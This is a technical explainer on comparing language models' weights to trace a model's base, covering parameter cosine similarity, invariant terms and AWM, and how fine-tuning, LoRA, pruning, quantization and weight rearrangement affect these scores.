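Learning rates and run lengths probably explain most of the disagreement. Among the released models, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights at least a hundred times further than DPO did. But when Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B by each method for 600 steps at a learning rate of 0.000005, the displacement was 0.0060 for supervised fine-tuning and 0.0029 for DPO, only about a twofold difference. With GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that grades each answer against other answers to the same prompt, 150 steps at a learning rate of 0.00001 gave a displacement of 0.0023. Reinforcement learning at the rates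 common in supervised fine-tuning would presumably move the weights much further than it did in the released models.

The training algorithm also affects how far the weights move. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained Qwen3-4B on four tasks in a row, once with GRPO and once with evolution strategies. Evolution strategies add random noise to the weights, test the altered copies and move towards the ones that do better. Both methods reached similar accuracy, but after the fourth task GRPO had changed the weights by a length of 1.84 and evolution strategies by 173, or 94 times as much.

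If the model's four billion weights have a typical size of 0.02, its parameter vector has a length of about 1,265. The displacements are then roughly 0.0015 and 0.14 of that length, and the implied PCS scores are 0.999999 and 0.991. How much a model has learned is a poor guide to how far its weights have moved. Most of the movement under evolution strategies was a random walk, and its length was within a few per cent of the value predicted from the noise settings.

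#### Few changed weights or many

Researchers also disagree about how many weights reinforcement learning changes. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that 68.5% to 96% of the weights stayed the same after reinforcement learning, counting differences of up to 0.00001 as no change. Only 6% to 15% stayed the same after supervised fine-tuning. *How and Why LLMs Generalize*, by contrast, reports that about 98% of the weights changed in every variant of Qwen3-14B. *What Broke & Why* uses a stricter standard, counting a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the typical spread in its matrix, and reports that reinforcement learning changed none.

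Rounding accounts for part of this. Developers often store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. If training updates the rounded weights directly, rounding cancels any step smaller than half the gap to the next number the format can store. In Shiromani's runs at the lowest learning rate, this kept 99% of the weights from changing. When he kept a more precise copy of the weights during the same training, all of them changed.

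None of this affects the cosine much, because the cosine depends on the total length of the change and hardly at all on how many weights change. Moving every weight by 0.001 produces a change of the same length as moving a tenth of them by 0.0032. But rounding does shorten the change. At the two lower learning rates, runs with the precise copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times further than runs without it, so a descendant trained without a precise copy will usually have a cosine slightly closer to 1.

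### LoRA

In practice, LoRA multiplies its correction BA by a constant factor, so the new matrix is

W′ = W + (α/k)BA,

where k is the rank, which is the number of columns in B and of rows in A, and α is a constant that the developer chooses. (Most papers call the rank r, the letter used here for displacement.) Nearly every entry of BA is nonzero, so LoRA changes nearly every entry of W.

Suppose W is 4,096 by 4,096 and its entries have a typical size of 0.02. Its length is then 0.02 × 4,096, or about 81.9. Suppose also that k is 8, α is 16, and the entries of A and B have a typical size of 0.01 after training.

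1. Each entry of BA is a sum of eight products of about 0.0001 each. With random signs, the sum has a typical size of √8 × 0.0001, or 0.00028.
2. Multiplying by α/k = 2 gives 0.00057.
3. The length of the whole change is 0.00057 × 4,096, or about 2.3.
4. The relative displacement is 2.3 / 81.9 = 0.028, and the cosine between W and W′ is 0.9996.

If B's entries were five times as large, the displacement would be 0.14 and the cosine 0.990, although the rank would still be 8. The rank limits how many independent directions the change can have, but not its length, which determines how far the vector turns.

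LoRA leaves every matrix without an adapter (the pair A and B) unchanged, which raises the score. Suppose the developer adapts two matrices in each of LLaMA-7B's 32 layers. These hold about 16% of the model's weights. If all weights have a similar size, a displacement of 0.028 in the adapted matrices becomes 0.028 × √0.16, or 0.011, for the whole vector, and the PCS is 0.9999.

In practice this advantage can disappear. Alpaca, whose developers trained all the weights, has a PCS of 0.9991 with LLaMA-7B. Alpaca-LoRA, a version of Alpaca trained with LoRA, has a lower PCS of 0.9987, and Baize, which also used LoRA, has 0.9973. The implied displacements are 0.042 for Alpaca, 0.051 for Alpaca-LoRA and 0.074 for Baize.

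Zeng and colleagues don't discuss the reason. It could plausibly be the learning rate, which developers usually set higher for LoRA than for full fine-tuning, but Baize's training data were also different. *What Broke & Why* reports the opposite order. Reinforcement learning with LoRA moved the feed-forward matrices by 0.00015, about a seventh as far as full training did. But the LoRA model had 32 billion parameters and the fully trained model had 14 billion, so this comparison doesn't isolate LoRA's effect either. These cases alone give an investigator no reason to expect LoRA models to score systematically higher or lower than others.

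#### Merging the adapter

Merging the adapter means adding the correction to the base weights. If a program reads an unmerged model and skips A and B, it compares the base with itself and gets a cosine similarity of exactly 1. If it includes them, the two parameter vectors have different lengths, and the extra entries have no counterparts in the base.

Many developers publish only the adapter. The investigator then has to supply the base weights, and the merged model will score close to 1 with whichever base the investigator picked. With the matrices in the example above, adding the same adapter to an unrelated model of the same shape would also give about 0.9996. PCS is therefore informative about a LoRA model's origin only if the developer has published merged weights.

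With merged weights, the difference between suspect and base can also show that the developer used LoRA, because the difference for each adapted matrix has a rank of at most k, apart from rounding errors. Full fine-tuning generally produces differences of much higher rank. Wang approximated the changes in three Qwen2.5 instruct models by low-rank matrices with an error of 5%. In 87 of the 88 layers, the approximation needed more numbers than the original layer, which for a square matrix means a rank of more than half the maximum. Mukherjee and colleagues found that the changes from reinforcement learning had more than 99% of the maximum rank, even where most weights had stayed the same. *Origin Tracer* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) uses the low rank of LoRA changes as a sign of descent and can detect it even after someone has rearranged the weights.

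### What happened when HuRef forced the score down

HuRef's necessity claim rests on an experiment in which Zeng and colleagues repeated Alpaca's fine-tuning but added to the training loss the absolute value of the cosine similarity between the model's weights and LLaMA-7B's. They tested the resulting models on eight standard benchmarks of reading, common sense and general knowledge.

| Model | PCS with LLaMA-7B | Implied displacement | Average benchmark score |
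|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 1 | 0 | 61.36 |
| Alpaca | 0.9991 | 0.042 | 62.54 |
| With the extra term | 0.9713 | 0.24 | 40.25 |
| With the extra term | 0.8721 | 0.56 | 33.38 |
| With the extra term | 0.8023 | 0.74 | 33.24 |
| With the extra term | 0.7756 | 0.81 | 33.52 |

All eight benchmarks are multiple-choice or yes/no tests, and guessing every answer would give an average score of about 34. By the time the PCS fell to 0.87, the model was doing no better than that. It had already lost most of the ability the benchmarks measure at a PCS of 0.9713, which corresponds to a turn of less than 14 degrees. At that point it still did better than guessing on some tests, such as PIQA, which asks about everyday physical tasks, but its score on HellaSwag, which asks for the most sensible continuation of a passage, had dropped from 75.64 to 31.16.

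Other ways of lowering the score might do less damage, because the extra term turns the vector in a particular direction. When the model has moved from V to V + D, with D perpendicular to V, a small step that lowers the cosine as fast as possible points along D − r²V. At Alpaca's displacement of 0.042, the second part is about 24 times shorter than the first. So the extra term mostly pushes each weight further the way it has already gone, however much damage that does. (Adam's separate scaling of each weight's update will have altered the actual steps somewhat.)

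Two results suggest that this direction is unusually damaging. Hoy and colleagues extended the change that GRPO had made to a model's weights past the point where training had stopped. Accuracy on the task soon fell, and general abilities declined faster than when the weights were moved equally far in a random direction. Shiromani found that the changes from supervised fine-tuning affect a model's predictions about five times as much as random changes of the same length. HuRef does not report the effect of moving LLaMA-7B by 0.24 in a random direction, so we don't know how much of the damage came from the distance and how much from the direction.

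Some working models have moved a similar distance or farther. Two late stretches of Olmo-3-7B's pretraining moved its weights by 0.37 and 0.38, which implies a cosine of about 0.93 to 0.94 between the start and end of each stretch. Both stretches ended in the base model that the Allen Institute released. Evolution strategies moved Qwen3-4B by roughly 0.14, on the assumed weight size, and its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by 3.7 points. That is a real loss, but the model is still usable. Wang also measured coding and mathematics models that Alibaba built from Qwen2.5 by continued pretraining. Their average cosines with the base were between 0.53 and 0.75, lower than any score in HuRef's experiment.

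Reordering hidden units, which needs no training, is the clearest counterexample to the necessity claim. Wang shuffled the 8,960 feed-forward units in one layer of Qwen2.5-1.5B, along with their connections. The layer's outputs changed by less than 0.00001, which is rounding error, but the average cosine between its feed-forward matrices and those of the instruct version fell from 1.000 to 0.002. A developer who did the same in every layer could lower a stolen model's score far below anything HuRef's extra term achieved.

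## Changed vocabularies, pruned layers and other mismatched shapes

Ordinary engineering can break coordinate correspondence even when nobody has deliberately shuffled the hidden units. Adding a token, removing a layer or attaching an image encoder changes the number of entries in the parameter vector, and cosine similarity isn't defined for two vectors with different numbers of entries. A program that still returns a score must be applying an extra rule, which can affect the score more than the weights do.

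### One extra token

The embedding matrix has one row for each token, and in LLaMA-style models it usually comes first in the parameter vector. Adding a row for a new token therefore shifts every weight after it. For example, suppose a toy model has two tokens, each with a one-number embedding, and eight other weights. Its descendant has a third token, with the embedding −1, and is otherwise an exact copy.

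| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 | |
| Descendant | 1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | −1 | −2 | 1 |

If a program cuts the longer list to ten entries, the products add up to −1 and both squared lengths are 35, so the cosine is −1/35, or about −0.03. Padding the shorter list with a zero instead also gives about −0.03, but the cosine over the ten weights that the models share is exactly 1.

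In LLaMA-2-7B each embedding has 4,096 numbers, so adding one token shifts every weight after the embedding matrix by 4,096 places in the flattened vector. The 32,000 original rows stay aligned but hold only 1.9% of the model's weights. If all weights have a similar size and the misaligned ones contribute nothing, an exact copy with one extra token would have a cosine similarity of about 0.02 with the original. LLaMA-2 and LLaMA-7B score 0.0151, although neither is the other's base model.

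This may be why two teams got opposite results for similar models. Zeng and colleagues reported a PCS of 0.9968 between LLaMA-7B and Chinese-LLaMA, a descendant with a larger vocabulary. In *REEF*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024) reported only 0.0127 between LLaMA-2-7B and its descendant Chinese-LLaMA-2-7B, whose developers had also expanded the vocabulary and trained the model on 13 billion tokens. That score is close to what misalignment alone would produce, but attributing it to misalignment is an inference, and the same table has equally low scores for WizardMath, CodeLlama and Llemma.

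### What the published programs do

The simplest program for comparing two models' weights this way is in a PyTorch forum thread, *Cosine similarity of model weights of two different checkpoints*. It joins each model's tensors into one vector, in the order the model lists them. This is safe for comparing two stages of one training run, which is the purpose in the thread. If the vectors differ in length, PyTorch's cosine function stops with an error, so anyone who scores mismatched models has to add a rule for handling the difference.

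The published descriptions don't state which rule the researchers used. Zeng and colleagues name a script that reproduces their PCS scores for the LLaMA family, but they describe all the models in that comparison as the same size and don't explain what happened to Chinese-LLaMA's extra rows. The instructions for AI45Lab's *REEF* code also name a PCS script but don't mention unequal lengths. *AWM* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses PCS as a baseline for many models with changed shapes without stating a rule. A published score near 0 for a mismatched pair could therefore come from cutting, padding or an automatic zero.

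AWM and HuRef's ICS can both compare models with different vocabularies. AWM, which compares query and key matrices, uses only the embedding rows of tokens that both vocabularies contain, and it still worked with about 100 shared tokens. ICS uses a fixed set of rare tokens. Zeng and colleagues fixed the set partly because developers may append tokens to a vocabulary, and matrix products built from whole vocabularies would then have different sizes.

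PCS needs a similar repair:

1. Match the two models' tensors by name, not by their place in the file. Allow for different naming schemes, and for formats that store several matrices as one.
2. In the embedding and output matrices, match rows by the text of the token. Row numbers are safe only if the developer added new tokens at the end.
3. Add up the products and squares over all matched weights and compute one cosine.
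4. Report what share of each model's weights the score covers, and list the rest.

Suppose a developer adds 20,000 tokens to LLaMA-2-7B. The embedding and output matrices together gain about 164 million weights, or 2.4% of the enlarged model, and the score covers the other 97.6%. Without the coverage figure, a reader couldn't tell this score from a 0.99 based on the embedding matrix alone, which would show only that the developer had reused the embeddings.

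### Scaling and rounding

Multiplying all weights by the same positive number doesn't change the cosine. But Zhang and colleagues scaled the weight matrices of three models by 0.8, compared each model with its original, and reported cosines of 0.9999 for LLaMA-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B and 0.9989 for Mistral-7B. They don't explain the difference. By the displacement formula, a cosine of 0.9989 would mean a change of 0.047 of the vector's length, slightly more than the change from Alpaca's fine-tuning.

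Rounding the stored weights can't explain this. In bfloat16, the typical rounding error is about 0.16% of a weight, which lowers the cosine only to 0.999999.

Rounding in the running totals can do more harm. Suppose each product is about 0.0004 and the program adds the products one at a time in the 32-bit format. Above 8,192, neighbouring numbers are about 0.001 apart, so adding 0.0004 no longer changes the total. The sum stops growing there, although the correct total for seven billion weights is about 2.7 million. The scaled model's products are smaller, so its totals stop growing at different points and the errors don't cancel in the cosine. Most numerical libraries reduce the problem by summing in blocks, and 64-bit totals practically remove it.

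The scaling may also have been incomplete. If a share q of the original's squared length stays unscaled, the cosine becomes

PCS = (q + 0.8(1 − q)) / √(q + 0.64(1 − q)).

This equals 0.9989 when q is about 3.7%. The normalisation gains may have been left unscaled, because they are vectors and Zhang and colleagues describe scaling weight matrices. Mistral-7B has about 266,000 gains, which would make up that share of its squared length if their typical size were 0.65, against 0.02 for the other weights. But this explanation doesn't fit LLaMA-2 well. If gains made up 1.5% of its squared length, as its score with LLaMA-7B might suggest, leaving them unscaled would have given 0.9995 instead of 0.9999.

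These errors are too small to hide a descendant, but they matter when someone uses the third or fourth decimal place to estimate how much a model's weights have changed. Comparing a model with a fully scaled copy of itself is an easy way to check the program, since any result other than 1 points to an error.

### Weights set to zero

Pruning makes a model smaller or faster by discarding weights. In unstructured pruning, the developer sets individual weights to zero and leaves every matrix the same shape, so the original and pruned parameter vectors still correspond entry by entry.

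Let A be the original vector and B the pruned one. Each entry of B is either the same as in A or zero, so every product aᵢbᵢ equals bᵢ², and A·B = ‖B‖². The cosine is therefore

PCS(A, B) = ‖B‖² / (‖A‖ × ‖B‖) = ‖B‖ / ‖A‖,

which is the square root of the share of squared length that survives. If the weights are 3, −2, 1 and 1 and the developer zeroes the last two, 13 of the original 15 survive and the cosine is √(13/15) = 0.93.

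The cosine with the original weights stays high after the smaller half is removed because small weights contribute little to the squared length. If the weights have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, the smaller half lies within 0.6745 standard deviations of zero and holds 7.1% of the squared length. Removing it leaves a cosine of √0.929 = 0.964. The table gives the same calculation for other amounts of pruning.

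| Weights set to zero | PCS if the smallest go | PCS if a random selection goes |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.998 | 0.894 |
| 50% | 0.964 | 0.707 |
| 70% | 0.885 | 0.548 |
| 90% | 0.663 | 0.316 |

Zhang and colleagues scored three versions of LLaMA-2-7B made by unstructured pruning and got 0.9560, 0.9620 and 0.9616. They say only that the pruning used "specific ratios". Under the Gaussian assumption, these scores correspond to zeroing the smallest 51% to 53% of the weights, so all three models were probably about half zeros.

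An exact match with 0.964 would be surprising, because the three methods (SparseGPT, Wanda and GBLM-Pruner) don't choose weights by size alone, real weights aren't perfectly Gaussian, and Zhang and colleagues say the models were trained further after pruning. But the scores rule out removing a random half of the weights, which would have given about 0.71.

### Units and layers removed

Structured pruning deletes whole hidden units, attention heads or layers, so the matrices shrink or disappear. Zhang and colleagues tested six Sheared-LLaMA models, which other researchers had pruned from LLaMA-2-7B to 1.3 or 2.7 billion parameters. All six had a PCS of 0.0000.

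These zeros don't show whether the surviving weights changed direction. LLaMA-2-7B's embeddings have 4,096 dimensions, while those of the pruned models have 2,048 or 2,560, so the flattened vectors become misaligned within the first token's row. If the program did compute a cosine between them, the result would typically be around 0.00003, which also prints as 0.0000. On the same six models, ICS ranged from 0.35 to 0.61. It was highest right after pruning and fell with continued pretraining, from 0.61 to 0.46 for the 2.7-billion-parameter model.

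A second experiment shows even more clearly that alignment is the problem. Zhang and colleagues deleted between 3 and 27 of LLaMA-2-7B's 32 layers without further training, and PCS failed every time. The remaining layers should have been exact copies of the originals, so comparing each with its true counterpart would have given a cosine of 1.

When a developer deletes layers, programs usually renumber the ones that remain, so matching layers by name is not enough. If layers 10 to 12 are removed, for example, the old layer 20 becomes layer 17. Zeng, Chen and colleagues solve this by computing a similarity for every possible pair of layers and using an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest total. An investigator could do the same with PCS. Matching 29 layers against 32 would take 928 comparisons. Searching for the best pairing also raises the scores of unrelated models a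 little, so an investigator should run the same search on unrelated models before choosing a cut-off.

When pruning reduces a model's width, each smaller matrix is a selection of rows and columns from the original. If the developer kept dimensions 2 and 4 of a four-dimensional embedding, the pruned model's two columns should match those two columns in the base. An investigator can find which columns the developer kept by comparing the two models' columns over the tokens they share, and then use the same selection in the rest of the network. The investigator must search separately for the remaining feed-forward units and attention heads. The cosine then covers every weight of the pruned model, but perhaps only a fifth of the base's.

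### Added layers

Developers can also enlarge an open model by adding layers or widening its feed-forward part, and then train it further. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) call this "weight repackaging" in *FNF* and argue that existing identification methods mostly overlook it.

The Korean company Upstage made SOLAR 10.7B by depth expansion. It took two copies of the 32-layer Mistral-7B, removed the last eight layers from the first and the first eight from the second, stacked the rest into a 48-layer model, and continued pretraining. SOLAR's first 24 layers therefore come from the Mistral layers with the same numbers, while layers 25 to 48 come from Mistral's layers 9 to 32.

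A comparison by name would pair SOLAR's layers 25 to 32 with the wrong Mistral layers and ignore SOLAR's layers 33 to 48. Before the further training, 24 of the 32 compared layers would have matched exactly and eight would have scored near zero. If all weights have a similar size, the overall score would have been about 0.76, which could easily be mistaken for the effect of heavy training. Scoring each layer separately would reveal the error. In the correct pairing, every SOLAR layer matches a Mistral layer, and Mistral's layers 9 to 24 each match two SOLAR layers.

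A wider feed-forward layer is simpler to handle if the developer appended the new units to the old ones. The original matrix is then a block inside the larger one, and the investigator compares only that block.

### Dense models turned into mixtures of experts

In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer has several feed-forward networks, called experts, and a small router that chooses which of them process each token. Converting an ordinary ("dense") model into one of these, called upcycling, avoids training the new model from scratch. Zeng, Chen and colleagues list ten upcycled models, and PCS detected none of them at a 1% false positive rate.

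The embeddings, attention matrices, gains and output matrix keep their shapes unless the developer changes them too, so an investigator can compare them by name. In LLaMA-2-7B these make up about 36% of the weights. The other 64% are in the feed-forward layers, and how to compare those depends on the conversion.

Some developers copy the whole feed-forward network into every expert. Each expert then has the same shape as the original network, so the investigator can compare them with it one at a time. Others divide the original hidden units among the experts, as in the LLaMA-MoE models built from LLaMA-2-7B. With 16 experts, each gets 688 of the original 11,008 units, and the investigator has to find out which ones. The router has no counterpart in the base model.

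### Added vision and audio

To make a language model accept images, developers usually attach an encoder, which turns the image into a series of vectors, and a connector, which converts these to the width of the model's embeddings. Audio models often work the same way. The language model inside keeps its shape, so an investigator can compare its tensors with the base's after removing any prefix that the new software added to their names. The examples in *AWM* include LLaVA, which adds vision to LLaMA-2, and Qwen-Audio, which adds sound to Qwen-7B.

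This score should exclude the encoder and connector, because the encoder often comes from a separate pretrained model. Suppose two unrelated language models with seven billion weights each use the same image encoder, which has 300 million weights. If all weights have similar magnitudes, the shared encoder alone would give the combined models a cosine of about 0.04, even though the language models have no common origin. An investigator can trace the encoder by scoring it separately against other encoders.

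### Quantized weights

Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, so that the model needs less memory. A common method divides the weights into small groups and gives each group a scale. It then replaces each weight with a whole number, for example between −7 and 7, and recovers an approximate weight by multiplying that number by the group's scale.

The numbers stored in a quantized model's file cannot be compared directly with the base's weights. Files often pack two 4-bit numbers into one byte, which changes the shape of the matrix, and different groups of weights have different scales. The investigator must first convert the file back into ordinary weights. Every tensor then has its original shape, and the whole model can be compared, apart from any changes the developer made separately.

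The remaining error should be small. In a group of 128 Gaussian weights, the largest is typically about 2.8 standard deviations from zero. With seven steps on each side of zero, each step is 0.4 standard deviations wide. A rounding error spread evenly over one step has a typical size of 0.4/√12 = 0.115 standard deviations, so the relative displacement is 0.115 and the predicted PCS is 0.993. With 8 bits there are 127 steps on each side, and the predicted PCS is 0.99998.

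These scores are calculated, not measured. Zhang and colleagues tested a 4-bit LLaMA-2-7B, but they compared its internal activations with the original's and did not report its PCS.

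## Rearranged weights and the comparisons that withstand them

Reordering hidden units is one of several ways to change a transformer's weights without changing its outputs. The others can also lower PCS, so a more robust test needs a score that none of these changes affect.

### Changes that preserve the outputs

Attention allows the most freedom. Let the row vector h be the model's internal vector at one position in the text. An attention layer multiplies h by a matrix Wq to get that position's query and by Wk to get its key. The score that determines how much position i takes from position j is the product of i's query and j's key,

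(hᵢWq)(hⱼWk)ᵀ = hᵢ Wq Wkᵀ hⱼᵀ,

where ᵀ turns rows into columns. Wq and Wk affect the score only through the product WqWkᵀ. If C is any invertible matrix, replacing Wq with WqC and Wk with WkC⁻ᵀ (C⁻ᵀ is the transposed inverse of C) leaves that product as it was:

WqC (WkC⁻ᵀ)ᵀ = Wq C C⁻¹ Wkᵀ = WqWkᵀ.

For example, let Wq = (2, 1) and Wk = (1, 3), so that their product is 2 + 3 = 5. Rotating both by a quarter turn gives (−1, 2) and (−3, 1), whose product is also 3 + 2 = 5. But the joined weights change from (2, 1, 1, 3) to (−1, 2, −3, 1). The products of their corresponding entries are −2, 2, −3 and 3, which sum to 0, so the cosine similarity is 0.

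The same freedom exists for the value matrix Wv, which determines what a position passes on, and the output matrix Wo, which converts the result back to the model's internal dimensions. In practice, each attention layer has several heads that compute their own scores, so C can mix numbers within a head but not between heads.

In LLaMA-style models, each feed-forward layer has two input matrices, called gate and up. The layer applies the activation function to the gate result, multiplies it by the up result unit by unit, and sends the product through a third matrix, called down. The table lists the main ways to change such a model's weights without changing its output.

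| Change | What compensates for it |
|---|---|
| Reorder the feed-forward units | the same reordering in gate, up and down |
| Reorder the embedding dimensions | the same reordering wherever a matrix or gain uses those dimensions |
| Flip the sign of an embedding dimension | a flipped sign wherever a matrix reads or writes that dimension |
| Multiply the embeddings by c | the same factor in everything the layers add to them |
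| Multiply up by c | a factor of 1/c in down |
| Replace Wq with WqC | WkC⁻ᵀ in place of Wk |
| Replace Wv with WvC | C⁻¹Wo in place of Wo |

In *HuRef*, Zeng and colleagues state that the reorderings and the paired attention changes are the only changes that preserve both a model's architecture and its outputs. This claim is too strong because it leaves out sign flips and scaling. *AWM*, a later paper by some of the same researchers, adds both.

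### What rotary encoding and RMSNorm rule out

LLaMA and many later models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which restricts C. RoPE splits each query and key into pairs of numbers, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and rotates that point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Position then affects the attention score only through the distance between the two tokens.

With RoPE, C cancels only if applying it before or after RoPE's rotations gives the same result. A quarter turn of one pair of dimensions meets this condition, because two rotations in the same plane can be applied in either order, but stretching the pair along one axis does not. So C can only rotate each pair by its own angle and scale it by a factor that the key cancels. In LLaMA-7B, where a head has 128 query dimensions, this reduces C from 16,384 free parameters to 64 angles and 64 scale factors. RoPE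 doesn't act on values, so it doesn't restrict changes to Wv and Wo.

RMSNorm, the normalisation step in these models, divides the internal vector by the root mean square of its entries, then multiplies each entry by its own gain. Reordering dimensions or flipping their signs doesn't change the root mean square, and the division removes any common scale factor, provided the small constant that RMSNorm adds to avoid dividing by zero is scaled too. Rotating the embedding space doesn't change the root mean square either, but it mixes dimensions that have different gains. Zeng, Chen and colleagues conclude that, in general, only reordering, sign flips and a common scale factor are compatible with RMSNorm.

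The older LayerNorm first subtracts the average of the entries. Flipping the sign of one dimension changes that average, so individual sign flips generally change the outputs of a model with LayerNorm.

### PCS on reordered models

Zhang and colleagues reordered the columns of Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen-1.5-7B, and each model's PCS with its original was 0.0000. But the reordering must also have changed the models' outputs, because a method that compares output scores gave 0.0000 for all three as well. Zhang and colleagues may not have carried the reordering through to the end of the model, or they may have reordered the output scores too. Wang's shuffled layer, described earlier, is better evidence because its outputs stayed the same while its cosine fell to 0.002.

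### Invariant terms: products that cancel the changes

HuRef's second score, ICS, compares products of matrices in which a reordering or a paired change cancels. The calculation has four steps:

1. Split a large standard body of text into tokens with the model's own vocabulary, and count how often each token occurs. Drop the tokens that never occur and keep the K rarest of the rest. HuRef uses K = 4,096.
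2. Put the embeddings of these tokens into a matrix X with one row per token.
3. For each of the last two layers, compute three products:
   - Ma = X Wq Wkᵀ Xᵀ
   - Mb = X Wv Wo Xᵀ
   - Mf = X W₁ W₂ Xᵀ, where W₁ and W₂ are the feed-forward layer's input and output matrices.
4. Flatten the six resulting matrices into one list of about 100 million numbers, do the same for the other model, and take the cosine.

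The entry of Ma in row i and column j is the attention score that tokens i and j would have if their embeddings went straight into that layer without normalisation. This never happens in the last layers of a real model, but the products only have to be the same for a model and its rearranged copy.

To see that they do, let P be a matrix that reorders the embedding dimensions, so that PPᵀ is the identity matrix. The rearranged model has XP in place of X, PᵀWqC in place of Wq, and PᵀWkC⁻ᵀ in place of Wk. Its first product is

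XP · PᵀWqC · C⁻¹WkᵀP · PᵀXᵀ = X (PPᵀ) Wq (CC⁻¹) Wkᵀ (PPᵀ) Xᵀ = X Wq Wkᵀ Xᵀ.

Each bracket equals the identity matrix and drops out. In Mb, the C in the value matrix cancels the C⁻¹ in the output matrix. In Mf, the reordering of the hidden units cancels with its inverse. Sign flips of the embedding dimensions cancel as P does, because flipping a sign twice restores it.

#### Why rare tokens and the last two layers

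Using a fixed number of rare tokens makes the products the same size for every vocabulary and avoids the embeddings that training changes most. It also keeps the products manageable, since LLaMA's full vocabulary of 32,000 tokens would give each one more than a billion entries. Dropping tokens that never occur in the text removes most of those a developer has added.

This choice has a side effect that Zeng and colleagues don't discuss. Two models with different vocabularies will have different lists of rare tokens, so row 17 can stand for one token in the first model and another in the second. That mismatch alone would push the score towards zero, even if the models are related.

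Restricting the products to two layers makes the result the same size for models of any depth, and Zeng and colleagues found that a few layers were enough to tell models apart. But a developer may remove or replace those layers. ICS eventually failed when Zhang and colleagues deleted more and more layers from LLaMA-2-7B.

#### How well ICS separates models

ICS identified the right base for all 51 descendants in HuRef. In a smaller comparison of two descendants from each of seven base models, the average ICS between descendant and base was 0.9956, and the lowest was 0.9898.

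The mean across the 28 independent models is 0.0038, but the outliers described earlier matter more for choosing a cut-off. OPT-6.7B and OPT-30B scored 0.46, higher than the 0.35 that Zhang and colleagues measured between LLaMA-2-7B and a real descendant, Sheared-LLaMA-1.3B. Any cut-off low enough to identify that descendant would also link the two OPT models. The two models in each outlying pair share a vocabulary, which is consistent with mismatched tokens causing some of the low scores in other pairs but doesn't prove it.

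On the three reordered models, ICS was 0.9847 for Mistral-7B, 0.9912 for Qwen-1.5-7B and 0.1918 for Llama-2-7B. All three would have scored 1 if the reordering had followed the algebra above, so these scores are another sign that something in this experiment was inconsistent.

Zhu and colleagues found a more serious weakness in ICS. Its terms don't cancel a wider class of output-preserving changes, in which other parts of the model compensate for what RMSNorm would otherwise block. The researchers applied these changes to LLaMA-2-7B and two of its descendants, then compared the results with the original LLaMA-2-7B.

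| Compared with LLaMA-2-7B | Ma | Mb | Mf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ordinary descendants | 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 | 0.99 to 1.00 |
| Three transformed models | 0.03 to 0.16 | 0.07 to 0.09 | 0.10 to 0.11 |
| Three independent models | 0.09 to 0.13 | −0.01 to 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.04 |

The transformed copy of LLaMA-2-7B gave exactly the same outputs as the original. Mb and Mf were slightly higher for the transformed models than for the independent ones, but three models in each group are too few to set a cut-off. Unrelated models can also score much higher than 0.1, as the OPT pair did.

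#### Comparing models without publishing weights

Because the products could reveal information about the weights, Zeng and colleagues propose publishing a picture of a dog that a neural network generates from them. Similar products give similar dogs. In a test, 72 college-educated participants saw a descendant's picture and picked the most similar one from the pictures of 18 base models. 94.74% of their answers were correct.

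To stop a developer from publishing a false picture, HuRef uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method for proving a statement without revealing the data behind it. The developer first publishes a commitment, which ties the developer to one set of weights without disclosing them, and then proves that the picture or the ICS comes from those weights. This would let the owner of a closed model take part in a comparison, but it requires the owner's cooperation.

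### AWM: undoing the rearrangement

AWM first works out how the embedding dimensions of two models correspond, and then compares their query and key matrices. Zeng, Chen and colleagues chose these matrices because RoPE restricts them so tightly. The procedure is:

1. Find the tokens that both vocabularies contain and take their rows from each embedding matrix. Each column then describes one embedding dimension across the same tokens.
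2. Compute the cosine between every column of model A and every column of model B, and ignore the signs for now.
3. Pair the columns one to one so that the total is as high as possible. This is a linear assignment problem, which the Hungarian algorithm solves exactly.
4. Where a matched pair has a negative cosine, record a sign flip.
5. Apply the same reordering and sign flips to A's query and key matrices.
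6. In each layer, compare the query matrices with each other and the key matrices with each other, and average the absolute values of the results.

Suppose models A and B share three tokens and each have two embedding dimensions. The columns of A's embedding matrix are (2, 1, −2) and (1, 2, 2), and B's are (−1, −2, −2) and (2, 1, −2). A's first column has a cosine of 0 with B's first and 1 with B's second. A's second column has a cosine of −1 with B's first and 0 with B's second. The best pairing therefore matches A's first column with B's second, and A's second column with B's first after a sign flip.

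After step 5, the query matrices may still differ by RoPE's rotations. AWM compares them using centered kernel alignment (CKA), a similarity measure that rotations don't affect, so it doesn't try to find the rotation angles.

CKA compares the relations between a matrix's rows instead of its individual entries. In an aligned query matrix W, each row belongs to one embedding dimension. For each model, CKA takes the dot product of every pair of rows and collects the results in a table, WWᵀ, which shows which embedding dimensions the layer treats alike. It then subtracts the averages and measures how well the two models' tables agree. A rotation U of the query dimensions changes W to WU but leaves the table unchanged, because WUUᵀWᵀ = WWᵀ.

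Ordinary CKA scores unrelated models too high. The diagonal of each table holds every row's product with itself, which is always positive, so any two tables are similar there. For two independent random 4,096 by 4,096 matrices, ordinary CKA is about 0.5. The unbiased version leaves out the diagonal and corrects the averages, which brings the expected value for unrelated matrices to about 0. The average fine-tuned descendant scored 356 standard deviations above unrelated pairs with unbiased CKA, compared with 18 with ordinary CKA.

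Zeng, Chen and colleagues reordered, scaled, rotated and flipped the signs of the weights of five models, including Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B, and AWM gave a similarity of 1.00 in every case. Eight descendants of LLaMA-2-7B scored between 0.968 and 0.9999, while eight independent models scored between 0.0004 and 0.0081. One comparison takes less than 30 seconds on an NVIDIA 3090, a consumer graphics card.

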